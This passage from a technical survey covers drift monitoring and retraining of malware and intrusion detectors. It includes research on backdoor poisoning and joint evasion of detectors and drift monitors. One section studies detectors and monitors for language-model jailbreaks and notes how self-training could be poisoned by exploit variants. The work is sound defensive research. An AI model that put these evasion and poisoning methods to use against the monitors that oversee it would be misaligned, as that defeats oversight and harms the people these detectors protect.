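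Saul and colleagues also had a language model write detection rules from records of what each program did when it ran in a sandbox. In September 2020, a detector built on these rules missed only 3.4% of the malware from known families. The rules may have aged more slowly because malware authors can change a file's bytes more easily than its behaviour. But the language model was much newer than the malware, so its training data may have included information about that malware. As a check, the group repeated the experiment with malware from 2026 and detected 94% of it. Those files all came from one year, so the check supports the rules' accuracy but provides little evidence of how they age.

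### Counting errors

A drift monitor is supposed to reveal this kind of decline while the detector is running. The most direct method is to track the error rate. The *drift detection method* (DDM), which Gama and colleagues published in 2004, uses the running error rate p after i labelled inputs. Chance variation gives p a standard deviation of

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) explains that the system starts saving recent inputs at the warning. When drift is signaled, it replaces the old model with one trained on those inputs.

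*Adaptive windowing* (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent results instead of one running average. It splits the window into an older and a newer part and signals drift when their averages differ by more than a threshold. The window's size adjusts to how long the data have been stable.

Both methods need correct labels when they track errors. Suppose a detector's error rate is 2% on its first 10,000 labelled inputs and then rises to 4%. On average, DDM signals drift after about 1,600 more labelled inputs. If analysts label 100 inputs a day, that takes about 16 days, plus any delay in labelling.

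The analysts also have to choose those inputs at random. If they label only the inputs that look most doubtful, as in active learning, the error rate in their sample will be higher than in the traffic as a whole, and it will change whenever the selection rule does.

DDM, which tracks the overall error rate, may also give no warning when a detector starts missing rare attacks. In a million inputs, the detector from the base-rate example makes about 1,000 false alarms and misses one of 100 attacks. If it starts to miss half of the attacks, its total errors rise only from about 1,001 to 1,050. If DDM has tracked the detector for a million inputs before the change, this increase is, on average, too small to reach even the warning level, however long the failure lasts and even if someone labels every input. Tracking the miss rate separately would reveal the failure, but only if analysts find enough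 of the missed attacks to measure it.

### Comparing input distributions

Other monitors need no labels because they compare the distribution of recent inputs with the distribution in a reference period. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* takes one number per input, such as a feature or the detector's score. For every possible value, it compares the share of inputs at or below that value in the two periods. The test statistic is the largest difference between these shares.

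The *population stability index* (PSI) divides the values into bins. With a share e of the reference inputs and a share a of the recent inputs in each bin, it adds up the following over all bins:

(a − e) · ln(a/e)

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI above 0.25 indicates a large change.

Suppose a mail filter's scores are divided into ten bins, each with 10% of the reference messages, and the reference and recent periods each contain a million messages. In one case, 50 of the recent messages are new attacks that all land in the same bin. In the other, 250,000 of the recent messages are copies of a harmless mailing, such as a bank's new terms and conditions. In both cases, the remaining messages are distributed as before.

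| | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| 50 new attacks | at most 0.00005 | 0.00000002 |
| 250,000 copies of a harmless mailing | at least 0.125 | 0.33 |
| Alarm level | 0.0019 (5% significance) | 0.25 |

The attacks make up 0.005% of the messages, so they can't change any cumulative share by more than that. An attacker would need to send about 1,900 of them to reach the alarm level. The mailing exceeds that level at least 65 times over, even though it doesn't require a new model. Removing exact copies first would prevent the false alarm, but the 50 attacks would remain just as hard to detect.

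Testing each feature separately can detect a change in a single feature, but it produces many false alarms. With LAMDA's 4,561 features and a 5% significance level, an operator should expect about 228 alarms per comparison even if nothing has changed. Counting inputs that contain a value absent from the reference data is often more useful for detecting rare attacks, if the attacker uses such a value.

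A large difference between distributions does not mean that the detector has become less accurate. Haque and colleagues used Jeffreys divergence, which has the same formula as the PSI, to compare the years in LAMDA. The divergence generally grew with the number of years between the two sets of apps, but the models' F1 scores were better between 2019 and 2022 than in 2018.

### Comparing one input with past examples

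Since averages over all traffic hide rare attacks, some monitors score every input separately. Transcendent, the rejection method of Barbero and colleagues, uses *conformal p-values*. *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for neural networks. This version divides the training data into several parts and, for each part, trains a model on all the others. The held-out part then serves as a reference set. An example counts as strange if the model assigns a low probability to even the most likely class.

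For a new input, the monitor takes the reference examples with the same predicted class and calculates

p = (number of reference examples at least as strange as the input) / (number of reference examples)

If the model classifies an app as harmless and 12 of 1,000 reference apps in that class are at least as strange as that app, p is 0.012. The monitor repeats this calculation for each part of the data and combines the results with a rule similar to a median.

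Transcendent calls an app's p-value for the predicted class its *credibility*. A low credibility means the app fits that class badly. The paper also calculates a *confidence*, which is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class, so a low confidence means the app fits another class well. If the same app, with a credibility of 0.012, has a p-value of 0.30 as malware, its confidence is 0.70 and the product of the two is 0.0084.

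A p-value of 0.012 means that about 1.2% of inputs would look at least this strange even if nothing had changed, not that the verdict has a 98.8% chance of being wrong. If a monitor receives a million inputs a day and quarantines every input with a p-value of 0.012 or lower, it will set aside about 12,000 a day without any drift. If analysts can review only 500 a day, the limit has to be about 0.0005. A reference set of 1,000 can't provide that precision, because its p-values come in steps of 0.001.

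Repeated examples in the reference set can make rare ones look like drift. The malware collection from the previous section has 900 near-identical files from one family and 100 files from ten small families. Suppose the model classifies the large family with high confidence and the others with less. A new file about as strange as the typical small-family file then has a p-value of 0.05, because about 50 of the 1,000 reference files are at least as strange. If the operator first removes all but one of the 900 near-identical files, 101 files remain and the p-value is 50/101, or about 0.50.

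An attacker can also exploit the reference set if the operator keeps adding to it. Suppose 50 strange but harmless programs enter the set of 1,000 in the earlier example. The suspicious app's p-value rises from 0.012 to 0.059 (62/1,050), although neither the app nor the classifier has changed.

### Distance in a learned space

CADE, a monitor from 2021, measures how far an input lies from the centre of each class. Measuring this distance on raw features works poorly because thousands of unimportant differences can outweigh an important one. CADE therefore trains an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from that list. The training penalty combines reconstruction errors with a term based on the distances between compressed examples. For two examples at distance d, this term is d² if they belong to the same class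 and max(0, m − d)² if they don't. It pulls examples of the same class together and pushes examples of different classes at least m apart.

After training, CADE averages the compressed examples of each class to get its centre. For class i, let t_i be the median distance of the training examples from the centre and MAD_i the median absolute deviation of those distances, multiplied by a constant. An input at distance d_i from the centre then gets the score

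A = the smallest value of |d_i − t_i| / MAD_i over all classes

Suppose a file lies 4 units from the harmless centre, where the median distance is 2 and the MAD is 0.4, and 9 units from the malware centre, where the median is 3 and the MAD is 0.5. Dividing each distance's absolute difference from the median by the MAD gives 5 and 12, and the file's score is the smaller value, 5. Haque and colleagues use the usual cut-off of 3.5, above which an input counts as drifting. Because the score uses absolute differences, a file exactly at the harmless centre would also score 5, even though it is highly typical of harmless files.

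CADE needs labels for training but not for scoring new inputs. When Haque and colleagues used it to adapt to drift, they measured an F1 score of 0.89 on API Graph but only 0.44 on LAMDA, where it missed 47% of malware and flagged 17% of harmless apps.

He and colleagues tested directly whether these scores identify a detector's mistakes. They trained a neural network with Drebin's features and used 4,410 malicious and 43,641 harmless apps from 2015 to 2020. For each monitor they calculated the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen misclassified app gets a higher drift score than a randomly chosen correctly classified one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

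| Year | The classifier's own uncertainty | Transcendent | CADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.631 | 0.733 | 0.721 |
| 2017 | 0.646 | 0.674 | 0.686 |
| 2018 | 0.600 | 0.587 | 0.739 |
| 2019 | 0.696 | 0.708 | 0.594 |
| 2020 | 0.662 | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Average | 0.647 | 0.660 | 0.645 |

On average, the two monitors did barely better than the classifier's uncertainty, which requires no extra computation. Their early advantage had disappeared by 2020, when CADE did slightly worse than guessing. A monitor that learns what normal data look like can become outdated along with the detector.

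The comparison is somewhat unfair to CADE, whose main purpose is to find new malware families rather than misclassified apps. He et al. were also promoting their own monitor. Still, for an operator who wants to know which verdicts are wrong, their test is closer to the real task than one that counts new families.

### Attacking the detector and the monitor together

If analysts review the files a drift monitor flags as unusual, malware has to get past both the detector and the monitor. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested this setup on Windows files from BODMAS and Android apps from AndroZoo. It paired a neural-network malware classifier with one of two drift monitors, CADE or Transcendent.

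In most of the experiments, analysts reviewed the 500 most drifted files of one month, which were 8% of the month's files in BODMAS and 12% in AndroZoo. An attack succeeded only if the classifier called the malware harmless and the monitor ranked it as less drifted than those 500. The attacker knew 10% of the training data, built substitute models from it and designed one change to apply to any file. To keep the malware working, the attacker could add feature values but not remove any. In BODMAS, only 17 of the 2,381 features could be changed this way.

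Without poisoning, larger changes to the files generally fooled the classifier more often. For BODMAS, attacks designed on a substitute classifier succeeded against the classifier alone 78% of the time at the smallest setting and every time at the two largest. Against the classifier and CADE together, a large change could succeed less often than a moderate one, because it made the files look unlike anything in the training data.

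In this study, Transcendent measured how far a file lay from the boundary between malware and harmless software, and treated files far from the boundary as normal. A large change can move malware far into the harmless side, where few real programs lie. CADE would detect such a file by its distance from the centre, but Transcendent may treat the harmless verdict as reliable because the file is far from the boundary.

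Yang, Lie and Papernot then used the same change as the trigger for a clean-label backdoor. They added it to harmless programs and retrained both the classifier and the monitor. Adding more poisoned files sometimes lowered the joint success rate. This happened with monitors built on an autoencoder, including CADE and one version of Transcendent. Their explanation is that the autoencoder has to keep the poisoned programs distinct to reconstruct them. There is little room near the harmless centre, so it moves them farther out, and malware with the trigger moves with them.

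The distance measurements support this for small autoencoders. An autoencoder that compressed BODMAS files to eight numbers placed files with one of the triggers an average of 1.15 units from the harmless centre after 100 poisoned files and 2.33 units after 1,000. With 128 numbers, the distances were 0.63 and 0.59, so the extra poison did not push the files away. On AndroZoo, the distance grew in most tests. Because it did not always grow, an operator shouldn't count on a poisoned monitor becoming stricter.

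The poisoning also added little to some of these attacks. On BODMAS, the largest change fooled the classifier every time without a backdoor when the attacker designed it on a substitute classifier. At the smallest setting, 1,000 poisoned files raised the success rate against the classifier alone from 78% to 86%.

For simplicity, the experiments assumed that every file added in retraining was poisoned. A real month's additions would also include genuine new software and malware, which would take up some of the autoencoder's capacity and give the classifier correct information about recent files. The largest test added 4,000 poisoned apps, which would take eight months to collect at 500 reviewed files a month, even if the attacker supplied every file. The results show how the monitors react to large amounts of poison, but not how often such an attack would work in practice.

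### Genuine drift or a staged change

All these monitors measure change, and an attacker can cause change on purpose. Korycki and Krawczyk describe three ways this can hurt an operator. A false drift signal when the data is stable can make the system replace a good model. Poisoned data injected during a real change can make the system adapt to that change more slowly. Staged inputs can also take up labelers' time because they look new.

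Poisoned examples that form a coherent pattern are much harder to reject than isolated ones, because together they look like a new kind of normal data. Isolated examples resemble noise, and a filter may catch some of them.

One way to separate changes staged by an attacker from genuine drift is to assume that real drift becomes more common over time, while attacks come and go and make up a small part of the data. One monitor based on this assumption is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent inputs and their labels. It calculates the average reconstruction error for each batch and signals drift when the error trend in earlier batches no longer helps predict the trend in later ones. To resist poisoning, its training limits the influence of extreme examples and switches off input values that resemble noise.

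The study tested its drift monitor on 12 data streams, including network intrusions and attacks by infected household devices. No collection of real staged drift existed, so the study created its own. One experiment gave 5% to 25% of the examples a random wrong label. Another inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 examples each. On the intrusion data, the monitor scored 0.83 with wrong labels, against 0.60 to 0.69 for five existing monitors. With artificial groups, it scored 0.76, against 0.35 to 0.47.

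These scores are hard to interpret because the paper defines the measure as the share of performance lost to poisoning but treats high values as good. By that definition, 0.83 would be a terrible result. The numbers make sense only if they are the share of performance that remained. The ranking is clear enough, since the new monitor came first on every stream. However, the experiments don't include an attacker who knows how the monitor works. Random wrong labels are a mild test compared with poison that grows slowly and imitates how real software spreads.

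A monitor that ignores small, temporary changes will miss some real attacks, because a new malware campaign may be small and short-lived. Kloft and Laskov's limit on the attacker's share of the traffic has the same problem.

A drift monitor that examines only the files cannot always distinguish poisoning from harmless drift, however much it is improved, because the same files can be submitted with either intent. Suppose a new compiler appears and 200 harmless programs built with it arrive in one week, all containing a value that no earlier program had. An attacker who plans to use that value as a trigger could submit the same 200 programs, and the monitor would have to give them the same scores.

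Bayes' theorem shows how much a monitor can help tell poisoning from genuine drift. Suppose one in 100 drift signals comes from poisoning. If a pattern is ten times as likely in a poisoning attack as in genuine drift, seeing it raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 9%. If the attacker imitates genuine drift perfectly, the pattern is equally likely in both cases and the probability stays at 1%. To learn more, the operator needs information from outside the files: who submitted them, whether the accounts are new, whether anyone uses the programs, and whether malware with the same unusual value turns up later.

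## Retraining experiments: what to label, keep and forget

An operator who has decided that a change is genuine still has to decide when to retrain the detector, which new inputs to add, who or what labels them, and how much old data to keep. Most of the experiments below repeat a monthly cycle in which the detector classifies a month's inputs, then the researchers label some of them and retrain it before it classifies the next month's.

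### Starting afresh or continuing

An operator can discard the old model and train a new one on all the stored data, or add the new examples and continue training the old model. For ridge regression, both procedures end at the same weights because the loss has a single minimum. A neural network's loss has many minima, so its final weights depend on the weights it starts from.

Continuing to train the existing network gives new examples more influence than retraining from scratch. With the usual loss for a two-class network, each example pushes the score in proportion to the gap between its label and the predicted probability. An old malicious file that the network already rates 99% likely to be malicious has a gap of 0.01, while a new one that it rates 10% likely has a gap of 0.90, so at first the new file pushes 90 times as hard. When training starts from scratch, the network has not fitted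 any examples yet, so they all push about equally.

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, recommend continuing to train the existing model rather than retraining it from scratch, because a month's new labels may make up less than 1% of the training set. Their results mostly support this. In one test on API Graph with 200 new labels a month, a network missed 19.7% of malware when retrained from scratch and 15.9% with continued training, although its false positive rate rose from 0.39% to 0.59%. On newer apps from AndroZoo, however, continued training with 400 labels a month made one detector miss 43.1% of malware instead of 29.8%, while its false positive rate fell from 0.63% to 0.37%.

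Continuing to train the old model also gives labelling mistakes more influence. A wrong label usually contradicts the old model's prediction, so a mislabelled example also starts with a large gap between the two.

### Keeping old data

The simplest policy is to keep everything, but then each retraining takes more compute than the last. An antivirus company can receive hundreds of thousands of new files a day. Training only on recent files takes less compute, but a network trained this way can lose its ability to recognise older threats, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Discarding old files also makes some attacks easier, as Kloft and Laskov showed with the moving mean.

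*Replay* is a compromise in which the operator stores some old examples and mixes them into each update. Choosing those examples at random preserves the model's ability to detect common threats better than its ability to detect rare ones. Suppose an operator randomly keeps 10,000 of a million old files, 20 of which belong to one malware family. On average, the stored sample contains 0.2 files from that family, and there is an 82% chance that it contains none.

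The operator could instead keep up to 20 files from each family, which takes at most 10,000 places if there are 500 families. But harmless programs have no family names, so the operator needs another way to group them, such as by developer. Also, if an attacker gets a harmless file into a small family with the label "malicious", the quota may keep it in the store much longer than random selection would.

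### Choosing what humans label

Active learning is meant to direct analysts' time to the inputs whose labels will help most. The usual method is *uncertainty sampling*, in which analysts label the apps with the highest uncertainty. Uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the more likely class, so an app with a 55% probability of being malicious has an uncertainty of 0.45, while an app with a 99% probability has an uncertainty of 0.01. Analysts may therefore never examine malware that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence.

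Chen and colleagues therefore also compare each app with labelled examples. Their network turns an app into a list of numbers and classifies the list. Training pulls apps from the same malware family as close together as possible. It tries to keep two harmless apps, or two malicious apps from different families, within a distance m of each other, and to keep harmless and malicious apps at least 2m apart. CADE, by contrast, pushes malware families as far from each other as from harmless apps. When Chen and colleagues trained a network using CADE's approach, half of the apps from one new family landed in or near the harmless region.

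To score a new app, the method assumes that the model's verdict is correct and calculates how badly the app would then fit its nearest labelled neighbours. The score is the sum of three terms:

- the average of max(0, d − m) over neighbours with the same label
- the average of max(0, 2m − d) over neighbours with the other label
- λ × (−ln q)

Here d is the distance to a neighbour, q is the probability the model gives its own verdict, and λ balances the terms. Suppose m and λ are both 1, and the model gives apps A and B each an 80% probability of being harmless. Uncertainty sampling ranks them equally. All of A's neighbours are harmless and closer than 1, so its score is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. B has harmless neighbours at distances of 0.6 and 1.2 and malicious ones at 0.8 and 1.0. Its score is 0.1 + 1.1 + 0.22 = 1.42, so B goes to an analyst before A.

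The group trained its first models on one year of apps, used the next six months to choose settings, and tested on the following 66 months of API Graph and 18 months of AndroZoo. About a tenth of the apps were malicious. The table compares the new method with a linear classifier that used uncertainty sampling, which was the best earlier method in most tests. Each cell gives the share of malware missed, with the false positive rate in brackets.

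| Labels per month | API Graph, linear classifier | API Graph, new method | AndroZoo, linear classifier | AndroZoo, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% (0.61%) | 15.2% (0.52%) | 48.8% (0.29%) | 27.7% (0.53%) |
| 100 | 15.4% (0.68%) | 13.7% (0.44%) | 43.1% (0.32%) | 27.4% (0.41%) |
| 200 | 14.1% (0.86%) | 9.4% (0.48%) | 40.3% (0.37%) | 27.7% (0.39%) |
| 400 | 12.9% (0.90%) | 7.8% (0.50%) | 34.7% (0.43%) | 21.5% (0.31%) |

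Chen and colleagues' new method reached an F1 score of 0.89 with 50 labels a month, which cover about 1% of the apps in API Graph. The earlier methods needed 400 labels to reach that score, so Chen and colleagues report an eightfold reduction in labeling. But when they improved CADE with some of their own engineering, it needed only 200 labels, which makes the reduction fourfold.

The largest benefit may come from labelling apps from a new family early. In June 2014 the new method and the linear classifier both missed every app from Mecor, a ransomware family that accounted for 47% of the missed malware. The new method selected some Mecor apps for labelling that month, and its F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. Uncertainty sampling selected none, and the linear classifier's score stayed low for the rest of the year. The AMD collection showed that most Mecor apps are near-copies of one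 another, which probably explains why a few labels were enough.

Duplicates may also have raised the scores in general. Alam and colleagues point out that both collections originally contained them, and use versions without them. Their version of API Graph has 1,447 malicious apps from 2012, compared with 3,061 in the original. They also report that adding pseudo-labels to the analysts' labels gave better results on Android malware than earlier active learning methods with the same labelling budget.

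### Attackers who want analysts to pick their files

Selecting unusual inputs for retraining lets an attacker get samples into the training set, which makes clean-label poisoning possible. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could design apps to get high scores, wait for analysts to label them correctly, and so move the decision boundary until other malware evades detection.

The selection step can also make poisoned apps a larger share of the labeled set than of the incoming apps. API Graph has about 4,000 apps a month in the test period. If an attacker submits ten of them, or 0.25%, a random choice of 50 would include one of the ten about once in eight months. If all ten score high enough to be selected, they take up 20% of the month's labels and displace ten other apps, which might have included another malware family like Mecor.

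Chen and colleagues did not test such an attack, and they call defending active learning against poisoning an open problem. An operator could limit how many labels go to one submitter or one group of near-copies, but an attacker with many accounts and varied files could get around the limit. Labelling some inputs at random as well would keep part of the labelling budget out of the attacker's control. It would also provide an unbiased error estimate, which selected inputs cannot.

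### Letting the model supply the labels

Pseudo-labels require no human labeling and are available immediately, but a model that trains on its own mistakes can become more confident in them. DroidEvolver, an early Android malware detector, updated itself with pseudo-labels. When other researchers tested it with a realistic share of malware, its performance collapsed. Alam and colleagues call this *self-poisoning*.

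Their method, ADAPT, accepts a pseudo-label only if the model is confident enough, and it uses separate thresholds for malware and harmless files. Drift affects malware more, so a single high threshold would admit plenty of harmless files and little new malware. Each month ADAPT moves each threshold towards the model's average confidence in that verdict:

new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × base threshold

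Suppose λ is 0.5. For malware, a base threshold of 0.90 and an average confidence of 0.70 give a new threshold of 0.80. For harmless files, a base threshold of 0.95 and an average confidence of 0.97 give a new threshold of 0.96. A file that the model classifies as malicious with a probability of 0.82 therefore enters the training set, while one that it classifies as harmless with a probability of 0.93 does not.

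ADAPT also creates extra training examples by replacing some of a file's feature values with values from other files of the same class. It keeps an altered example only if the current model still gives it the original label. Another step, *mixup*, blends two files and their labels. A mixture of 70% malware and 30% harmless software gets the label 0.7, which discourages overconfident predictions.

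The table gives ADAPT's results for the type of model that did best with it on each collection. Each cell again gives the share of malware missed, with the false positive rate in brackets. The last column gives results for the same type of model retrained on correct labels without ADAPT's extra examples.

| Collection and model | No retraining | ADAPT | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2019–21, XGBoost | 65.6% (0.66%) | 56.6% (0.24%) | 41.2% (0.52%) |
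| API Graph, neural network | 49.9% (1.67%) | 29.4% (0.81%) | 14.4% (0.45%) |
| BODMAS, XGBoost | 1.2% (0.30%) | 0.6% (0.24%) | 0.6% (0.21%) |
| EMBER (Windows files), XGBoost | 11.4% (3.58%) | 8.7% (4.45%) | 10.1% (3.46%) |
| PDF files, random forest | 3.3% (0.07%) | 1.3% (0.09%) | 1.9% (0.08%) |

Retraining on pseudo-labels worked nearly as well as retraining on correct labels where there was little drift. It worked much less well than correct labels on the two Android collections, where detectors most needed improvement. Changing the model could also change the result. With XGBoost on API Graph, ADAPT reduced missed malware from 42.7% to 22.2% but more than doubled the false positive rate, from 0.97% to 2.26%.

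Other self-training methods failed badly. One flagged 91.8% of the harmless files in EMBER while missing 1.8% of the malware. On PDF files, the same method flagged only 0.01% of the harmless files but missed 80% of the malware. ADAPT also needs more human labels than its name for the approach suggests. The researchers tried 200 combinations of settings for each method and chose among them using labelled data from after the training period. An operator without such data would have to guess the settings or, as the researchers did for EMBER, borrow them from another dataset.

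### Self-training against jailbreaks

Self-training worked much better in a study of jailbreaks. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The jailbreaks were general-purpose texts, called *exploits*, that a user can combine with any harmful request.

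About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a simulation. The group took 76 exploits from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on them, and drew ten a day. Half of the draws simulated novices, who pick exploits in proportion to their votes, and half simulated experienced users, who pick the ones gaining votes fastest. The group paired each exploit it drew with a different harmful request. Most of the other jailbreaks came from internet forums, and the group relabelled them by hand.

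The group first trained the detector, a language model with three billion parameters, on one month of correctly labelled prompts. Without retraining, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In self-training, the model labelled all the new prompts each week, and the group then retrained it on everything collected so far. Over the whole test period, this reduced missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3% at the same false positive rate, and retraining on correct labels did no better.

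These figures are based on few errors, since a false positive rate of 0.1% means the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 20 harmless prompts. Repetition also made the task easier. Each of the 76 exploits appears about 40 times on average, with different requests, so once the detector had recognised an exploit and trained on it, later uses were near-copies of what it had already seen.

Self-training needed enough labelled data at the start. With one week of labelled prompts instead of a month, the detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the table shows the share of jailbreaks each version missed at 0.3%.

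| Initial labels and retraining interval | No retraining | Correct labels | Self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, weekly | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week, weekly | 4.5% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| One week, monthly | 4.5% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| One week, every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% | 4.5% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, self-training after a one-week start was worse than leaving the detector unchanged. The detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 3.7% with retraining every two months, compared with 2.0% without retraining. Piet and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but misses increased steadily as retraining became less frequent.

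They also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the prompts the model was least certain about. At a false positive rate of 1%, misses rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly more than without retraining. Active learning selects uncertain inputs because a human will correct the model's mistakes on them. If the model labels them itself, the same rule fills the training set with the model's least reliable labels.

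#### A monitor for new kinds of jailbreak

Piet and colleagues expected self-training to fail on an entirely new kind of attack, so they built a separate monitor that judges a prompt by its effect. If a language model's reply looks harmful, the monitor uses another language model to separate the exploit from the request. It then combines the exploit with ten harmful requests of different kinds, and reports a jailbreak if the replies contain at least five kinds of harm. If the replies all contain the same kind of harm, the model is probably still answering the original request, and the exploit does not work for other requests.

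At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply and 18.5% of all attempts, so it was worse than the self-trained detector on familiar jailbreaks. It was better on two types of computer-generated attack that were not in the data. It found 40% of 1,600 prompts made with AutoDAN, compared with 9% for the detector, and 59% of 1,200 made with GCG, compared with 12% for the detector.

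When Piet and colleagues ran the monitor on everything the detector had passed, misses fell from 0.2% to 0.1%, but the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. They suggest using the monitor mainly to find new attacks for human analysts, because it makes too many mistakes to label training data on its own.

The study assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or do not try to get past it, so its good results may not hold for an operator whose attackers do. An attacker who finds an exploit that the detector misses could send many variants of it, and self-training would label them all harmless. The data also cover only single messages from 2023, and Piet and colleagues acknowledge that attacks spread over several messages may drift differently.

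### When to retrain

Retraining on a fixed schedule is easy to plan but may waste computing time when nothing has changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, from August 2026, compares fixed-schedule retraining with never retraining and with retraining only when a monitor signals drift. The researchers sorted the apps in five Android malware families by date, divided each family into batches of 50, and trained classifiers to distinguish one family from another.

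Without retraining, a neural network was right 82.5% of the time. Retraining on every batch raised this to 96.7%. With a monitor for changes in the share of outliers, the network was right 94.9% of the time and needed about 65% fewer retrainings. The experiments included no harmless apps, so they have no false positive rate and cannot show whether the same schedule would suit a detector.

The design of the experiments favours retraining. For every batch, the researchers tried up to 100 settings and kept the one that did best on the test apps. The retrained network therefore had settings tuned to every test, while the unchanged network's were tuned only to the first. Each retrained model also learned from 30 apps in a batch and classified the other 20, which assumes that correct labels arrive immediately. The reduction in the number of retrainings is more convincing than the accuracy figures,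 because the number of drift signals does not depend on the classifier's settings.

The best retraining interval also depends on how good the labels are. When the detector started with a month of correct labels, weekly and monthly self-training both missed 0.3% of jailbreaks in the last month of the data, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With only a week of correct labels at the start, monthly self-training was clearly worse than weekly.

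A drift trigger should probably supplement a retraining schedule rather than replace it. A rare attack may change the data too little to set off the trigger, and an attacker who can deliberately cause drift can choose when the operator retrains.

### Can a retrained detector still be evaded?

Adapting a detector to drift does not protect it from files designed to deceive it. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested this on AdvDA, a Windows malware detector from an earlier study. AdvDA was designed for operators with few new labels, and the earlier study found that neither training from scratch nor continued training worked well with so few.

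AdvDA trains a detector on old and new files together, while a second network is trained to predict from the detector's internal features whether a file is old or new. The detector learns features that make this prediction difficult, so that what it learns from the many old labels also applies to new files. Each month, Li and colleagues combined 500 randomly chosen new files with the same set of old ones and discarded the previous month's new files. They tested the detector on malware from August to December 2024.

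AdvDA was tested against two attacks. In the first, the attacker knew the whole model and made tiny changes to the image that AdvDA computes from a file. This attack succeeded every time at false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, but it is a worst case because an altered image may not correspond to a working program. The second attack, MalGuise, is more realistic. It changes the program itself by redirecting some of its function calls through added code, and it requires only the detector's scores. It succeeded 13% of the time on average over the same three false positive rates. AdvDA's image-based design probably explains the low figure, since MalGuise succeeded over 90% of the time against a different detector that reads raw bytes, at a false positive rate of 1%.

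Training on attacked files helped only against the same kind of attack. Averaged over the three false positive rates, training on new files altered by MalGuise reduced that attack's success rate to 5.1%, but the image attack still succeeded every time. Altering the old files as well reduced MalGuise's success rate to 3.2%, but made the detector find a much smaller share of ordinary malware and took 77 times as long as training without a defence. To compare all versions of the detector fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that every version detected, sometimes as few as 54 files. These were the easiest files to detect, so attacks on typical malware may succeed more often.

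The experiments tested evasion, not poisoning. The 500 new files each month had correct labels, so a file that had evaded the detector could not enter the next training set labeled as harmless, as it could with pseudo-labels.

### How missed attacks confirm themselves

Many operators examine only the inputs their detector flags. If they also label all other inputs harmless, each missed attack enters the next model's training data with the wrong label.

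Suppose a detector receives 1,000 files from a new malware family in each round, all with one feature that occurs nowhere else. The detector adds this feature's weight to a score from the file's other features and flags the file if the total exceeds 0.2. Across the family, the score from the other features is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The new feature's weight starts at zero, so the detector flags 40% of the files in the first round. Analysts confirm that these 400 files are malicious, and the other 600 enter the training set labelled harmless. After each round, the operator recalculates the weight from all rounds so far with the ridge formula (k − j) / (k + j + L), where k is the number of files labelled malicious, j is the number labelled harmless, and L = 10.

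| Round | Weight of the new feature | Files flagged | Files missed and labelled harmless | Files flagged if all past labels were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 301 | 699 | 895 |
| 3 | −0.30 | 251 | 749 | 898 |

The detector gets worse although the malware has not changed and all the analysts' labels are correct. The operator's figures would not show this, because every alarm from this family is real, the false positive rate does not change (no harmless file has the feature), and the missed files count as correct verdicts. The operator could even take the falling number of alarms as a sign that the campaign is ending.

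Whether self-training raises or lowers the detection rate depends on the rate in the first round. If the detector had flagged 60% of the files in that round, the weight would have become positive, and the detector would have flagged about 70% in the second round and 75% in the third. This may explain much of the success with jailbreaks, since the first detector already recognised nearly all of them and the correct labels therefore outnumbered the wrong ones. That detector found only 12% of the GCG prompts, so self-training would probably have reinforced the misses if many of these prompts had arrived.

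Leaving unflagged files out of training prevents the wrong labels. In the example, the 400 confirmed files alone would give the feature a weight of 0.98, and the detector would flag 888 files in the next round. But the operator then needs harmless examples from another source, and a family that the detector never flags still adds no training examples.

Random checks of unflagged files are unlikely to catch the problem early. If the 600 missed files are among a million that passed, a random sample of 500 contains 0.3 of them on average and has a 74% chance of containing none. A separate detector with different weaknesses, such as the monitor for jailbreaks, can search the unflagged files far more efficiently.

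### Late and revised labels

Correct labels may arrive long after an input does, which limits the value of frequent retraining. If labels take 60 days to arrive and retraining is monthly, a detector's newest labelled training data are 75 days old on average while it is in use. Weekly retraining reduces this only to about 64 days. If labels arrived immediately, the same change would reduce the average age from 15 days to about four.

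Most experiments avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues simulated their analysts by looking up labels on VirusTotal years later and making them available at the end of each month. A real operator would have to wait or use early verdicts, which may change, as some of the labels in LAMDA did.

A late correction still helps if the operator applies it to the stored data. In the example above, suppose the correct labels for the 600 files missed in round 1 arrive just before round 3. The feature's weight rises from −0.30 to 0.30, and the detector flags 550 files in round 3 instead of 251. The operator therefore has to record where each label came from and replace pseudo-labels when better ones arrive.

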